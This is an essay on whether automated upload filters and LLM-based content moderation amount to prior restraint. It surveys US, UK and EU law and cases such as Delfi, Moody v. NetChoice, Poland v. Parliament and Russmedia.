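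*Policy Over Purpose*, an audit published in November 2026, tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use with pride. No system reliably agreed with the community's own judgment, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. *Case as Judge*, published the same month, proposes keeping a platform's policy in a library of past cases outside the model. The method still depends on how accurate, balanced and up to date the library is. If norms shift and nobody adds new cases, the filter will keep enforcing the old norms, which is the danger that Chiao and Harel describe.

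Language models could also improve the procedure around a moderation decision. For *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law about her year-long study of such moderation. Wisniak saw the most promise in using the models to suggest that users reword abusive posts, explain why a post was flagged, and help users appeal. Users would see the suggestion to reword before publishing but could ignore it, so it avoids much of the objection to prior restraint. Wisniak warned, though, that it could feel like "Big Brother". In 2025 she still considered automated removal too risky.

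Explanations would make a block easier to contest, as Just Security also argued, but only if they reflect how the model reached its decision. The audit of reclaimed slurs gives some reason to doubt that they do. Wisniak was also concerned about protest and other unusual speech, which training data represents poorly. She based this concern partly on imagining possible harms and asking engineers whether they were plausible, so it is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

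Her concern about appeals follows more directly from how companies buy and use these models. Many platforms adapt a model that another company built, so a mistake in the original can spread to all of them. Llansó raised a similar fear about shared hashes in 2016. When such a filter blocks a post, the user may not know which company to appeal to, and both companies may be unable to explain the decision.

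## Private platforms, legal mandates and what courts allow

Courts treat a filter differently depending on whether a legislature ordered it or a company adopted it, and, if a company did, whether it feared liability or simply wanted the filter, though a blocked post looks the same to its author in every case.

### Filters the law requires

If a statute orders every social network to screen posts for terrorist propaganda and block it, the legal limits on prior restraint apply because the restriction comes from the government, even though a company runs the software. The statute would probably have to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint in the United States, and it would face careful scrutiny in Europe.

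Llansó and colleagues advised lawmakers not to mandate automated screening, for two reasons. First, they considered automated moderation "neither reliable nor effective", though better software could change that. Second, they argued that mandatory screening is prior restraint, which is "generally prohibited under freedom of expression doctrines". That fairly describes American law but is too strong for European law.

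### Filters adopted to avoid liability

A law can lead platforms to adopt the same filter without mentioning filters. If a platform is liable for every unlawful post it hosts, including posts nobody has reported, its safest course is to check everything before publishing it. EFF therefore objects to general monitoring both when a law requires it and when legal risk makes it effectively mandatory.

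Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, describes this pressure as a way for governments to censor speech through private companies. The article draws on the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who uses the term "collateral censorship" for cases where a state threatens a company with liability and the company silences its users to protect itself. The company risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful post up but usually loses little by blocking a lawful one. Balkin thought such liability had many features of a prior restraint, though it was technically not identical to a classic one.

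A liability law is formally a subsequent punishment of the platform, even if in practice it keeps users' posts from appearing. American courts can look past the form when officials pressure particular companies, as the Supreme Court did with Rhode Island's book commission in *Bantam Books*. That precedent is harder to apply to a statute that makes all platforms liable. The question arises less often in the United States because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

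Bloch-Wehba also warns that when officials informally press a company to enforce its own terms of service more strictly, no legislature votes on the restriction and the public may never learn of it. Filters can also create new records for the police. For example, YouTube's software might block a television report about the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. If investigators then demanded the details of everyone who had tried to upload a "terrorist" video, the person who uploaded the report would be on the list, even though nobody ever saw the video.

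Llansó and colleagues recommended that liability laws neither require filters nor make protection from liability depend on using them.

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content shows how hard it is to tell whether a platform filters under legal pressure or by choice. A platform that has received at least two removal orders within twelve months may have to take "specific measures" against such content, though the regulation does not require these to include automated tools. Vargas Penagos notes that Meta's reports under the regulation nevertheless describe matching software that stops known terrorist content before it reaches Facebook or Instagram. But Meta had helped to set up the shared hash database years before the regulation, so the reports do not prove that the regulation caused the filtering.

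The United Kingdom's Online Safety Bill went further. Clause 9(2)(a) required platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent people from "encountering" certain illegal content, including terrorist material, fraud and some public order offences. It did not mention upload filters. While Parliament was debating the bill, Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, asked lawyers whether the clause was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The advice, *The Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* (2023), concluded that platforms could hardly comply without screening posts at upload, and called this prior restraint.

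The lawyers thought the bill's incentives were badly unbalanced. A platform that failed in its duty risked a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, but it could block a post with only "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post was illegal. It did not have to tell users that it had blocked their posts, or why. Users who found out could complain, but the bill set no deadline for a reply and gave them no right to compensation.

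The advice also raised a problem of foreseeability. Under the Convention, people must be able to predict, with legal advice if necessary, how a restriction on speech will affect them. Courts tolerate some vague public order offences partly because speakers can consult a lawyer, but a lawyer cannot tell someone how a company's secret software will classify a post about the political situation in Gaza. The filter might misclassify legitimate debate as support for Hamas, which is banned in Britain.

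This was an opinion for a campaigning client about a draft law, not a court ruling. The bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and section 10 now contains the duty to prevent encounters with illegal content. The first codes of practice on illegal content from Ofcom, the regulator, took effect in March 2025. They recommend hash matching for known child abuse images on certain higher-risk services, rather than a filter that checks every post against every listed offence. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the duty. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist material and to intimate images shared without consent. These measures are much narrower than the lawyers feared, but the wording of section 10 would allow broader ones.

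### Filters a platform chooses freely

American prior-restraint law does not apply to a hobby forum that chooses to screen every comment before displaying it, because the First Amendment limits only the government. The amendment also protects the forum's own choices about what to publish. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, and industry trade associations challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed like Facebook's and how to arrange them. The Court left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A state that banned upload filters might therefore violate the platforms'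 First Amendment rights.

This objection is serious against the claim that all upload filters are unconstitutional, but Llansó and colleagues did not make that claim. They preferred voluntary filters to mandatory ones, provided that platforms protected users against errors, discrimination, surveillance and unfair procedures. They did call automatic pre-screening prior restraint without limiting the term to government mandates. In American law, applying that term to a filter that a platform has freely chosen criticizes the procedure but gives no ground for a lawsuit.

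The legal scholar Enrique Armijo develops that criticism. He accepts that a platform's algorithmic moderation is its own protected speech, and that users have no better free-speech claim against software than against a human moderator. But he argues that automated filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint. Users get no notice before the block and no reasons that a layperson could understand, and the software inevitably blocks too much. He therefore calls for many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment requires when a government restricts speech.

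Imposing these rights by law is harder than justifying them, because if moderation is protected speech, a law that makes a platform explain each decision burdens that speech. The Florida and Texas laws both required individual explanations, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether such requirements unduly burden the platforms' expression. A platform that offers notice and appeals voluntarily can also withdraw them.

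European law gives users firmer protection. The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states, but it obliges them to protect free expression from undue interference by private companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, requires platforms to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and to give users reasons for them. The DSA also lets platforms search for illegal content on their own initiative without losing their liability protection, if they act diligently and in good faith.

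Voluntary filtering may not stay voluntary, however. Vargas Penagos cites Martin Husovec, a DSA specialist, who doubts that the largest platforms' measures are truly voluntary when the law also requires those platforms to reduce the risks their services create. Another scholar, Séverine Dusollier, argues that the Copyright Directive turned YouTube's voluntary use of Content ID into a legal obligation. This is a problem for the working paper's preference for voluntary filters, because each filter that works makes a mandate look more reasonable.

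### How Europe came to accept filtering

Two European courts shaped the present rules. The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law and can strike down EU legislation that violates fundamental rights.

In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered hateful comments readers had posted on the news portal Delfi. The portal had a filter for banned words and a system for reporting comments, but the unlawful ones stayed online for six weeks. The majority held that a state may make a large commercial portal liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful comments promptly, even when nobody has complained.

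Two dissenting judges, András Sajó and Nona Tsotsoria, made an argument close to Llansó's five years before her article. They argued that a portal required to remove comments it does not yet know about must monitor everything constantly, and they considered this a blanket prior restraint. They also criticised the majority for assuming that a filter should have caught these comments without asking how good the available technology was. Less than a year later, in a case about two Hungarian websites, the court held that expecting operators to foresee unlawful comments could require "excessive and impracticable forethought".

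In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the court moved back toward supporting filtering. It accepted the criminal conviction of a French politician who had been slow to deal with hateful comments that other people left on his Facebook page. It said that "a minimum degree of subsequent moderation or automatic filtering would be desirable" to identify clearly unlawful comments quickly, even if no injured party has reported them. This gives upload filters only limited support, because the court called filtering desirable, not compulsory, and offered later moderation as an alternative. It also referred to deleting comments within a reasonable time, which implies that they have already appeared.

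In two cases brought by a Belgian copyright society, in 2011 and 2012, the CJEU relied on the EU's ban on general monitoring. It held that a court could not order an internet provider or a social network to filter all its users' files indefinitely at its own expense. The court added that the filters might not distinguish lawful from unlawful content, which would interfere with free expression.

In 2019 the CJEU narrowed that protection. An Austrian politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, wanted Facebook to remove a post calling her a "corrupt oaf", along with any copies. The CJEU allowed national courts to order the removal of identical posts and of differently worded posts with an equivalent meaning, as long as Facebook did not have to make its own legal assessment. It thought automated tools would make this unnecessary. Bloch-Wehba objects that the court had no evidence for this and did not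 consider how software would distinguish a defamatory post from a news report about the case. Vargas Penagos adds that someone at Facebook still has to decide what the software should treat as equivalent.

After that ruling, whether monitoring counted as "general" depended on what the platform was looking for, not on how much it examined. A platform might therefore scan every post for one particular insult without engaging in general monitoring. Llansó's first premise still holds under that interpretation, because the filter screens everyone's posts, but the premise loses much of its legal force.

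Poland then asked the CJEU to annul the part of the Copyright Directive's Article 17 that makes platforms prevent infringing uploads. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that platforms might have no practical alternative to filters and that this restricted free expression. It nevertheless upheld the rule because of several safeguards:

- Platforms must make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually achieve the result of keeping lawful uploads available.
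- Users may quote, criticise and parody protected works.
- Copyright holders must first give platforms the relevant and necessary information about their works.
- The rule may not lead to general monitoring.
- Users can complain about a block and seek redress.

The European Commission's non-binding guidance adds that platforms should automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads. Some scholars infer that all other uploads should be presumed lawful and stay online during any dispute.

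These safeguards depend on the software and procedures that apply them. In 2021 a police officer in Oakland, California, played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" while activists were filming him. He told them they could record what they liked, but that he knew it could not go on YouTube. A filter that matches only the song would block the video even though its subject is the officer's conduct. A rule against blocking lawful uploads helps the activists immediately only if the software can recognise that difference. Otherwise they have to complain and wait, whereas Maryland's film censors had to go to court themselves to justify a ban.

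Bloch-Wehba argues that regulators should require appeals and judicial review because filters resemble prior restraints. She also wants platforms to disclose when and why they screen posts before publication, and to audit whether error rates differ between languages or groups of speakers. Reports that cover only complaints about published posts would miss much of this filtering, because posts blocked before publication never draw such complaints.

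### *Russmedia* and checks before publication

On 1 August 2018 somebody used a Romanian online marketplace to advertise falsely that a woman was offering sexual services. The advertisement included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. Russmedia, the marketplace's owner, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court ordered the company to pay her €7,000, a second court reversed the decision, and a third referred the case to the CJEU.

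The CJEU ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia was responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for personal data in its users' advertisements. According to the CJEU's press release, *Data protection* (2025), before publishing advertisements, a marketplace must identify those that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse publication unless the advertiser shows that the person has explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies. The marketplace cannot avoid these duties by relying on the liability protection for hosting companies.

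Even removal within an hour came too late, so there is a strong case for acting early. Yet this duty resembles licensing more than an ordinary upload filter does. Software might detect that an advertisement concerns somebody's sex life, but the text alone cannot show who wrote it or whether that person consented. An honest advertiser may therefore have to prove her identity before the advertisement can appear. She would face that burden, and any delay it caused, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

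Commentators disagree about how many services the ruling affects. Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible...* (2025) argued that no website hosting users' posts could now operate lawfully in the EU. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, is more cautious, because the judgment depended on the data being sensitive and on the particular facts. But some of those facts are common elsewhere, since many social networks also allow anonymous posts, earn money from advertising and claim broad rights to reuse what people upload.

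The CJEU said these checks were not general monitoring but, as Woods points out, did not explain why. A search for known child abuse images has a defined target, whereas a search for sensitive data could require a platform to interpret every new post. Woods also asks what proof of identity would be enough, and whether people could still post anonymously.

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. When platforms check users' ages to protect children, the EDPB wants them to avoid methods that allow "unambiguous online identification". The guidance does not contradict *Russmedia*, because age checks and consent to an advertisement are different matters. But a marketplace that verifies its advertisers will have to collect the kind of identifying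 information that the EDPB wants platforms to avoid in age checks.

### Classification without a ban

None of these rulings refutes Llansó's claim that an upload filter is a prior restraint, and the *Delfi* dissenters made much the same claim. In *Poland*, the CJEU treated filtering before publication as a restriction on expression and required "a particularly tight legal framework", a standard it took from the human rights court's decisions on prior restraint. *Russmedia* is less helpful to her argument because it requires checks before publication on data protection grounds.

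Both the European courts and EU legislators have rejected the view that filters should be banned because they are prior restraints. During negotiations over the DSA, a European Parliament committee proposed forbidding most automated controls before publication, but the final law does not mention upload filters. Accuracy therefore matters more in Europe than the title of Llansó's article suggests. Better AI cannot stop a filter from being a prior restraint, but it can help make the filter lawful, because European courts ask whether a filter can distinguish lawful posts from unlawful ones.
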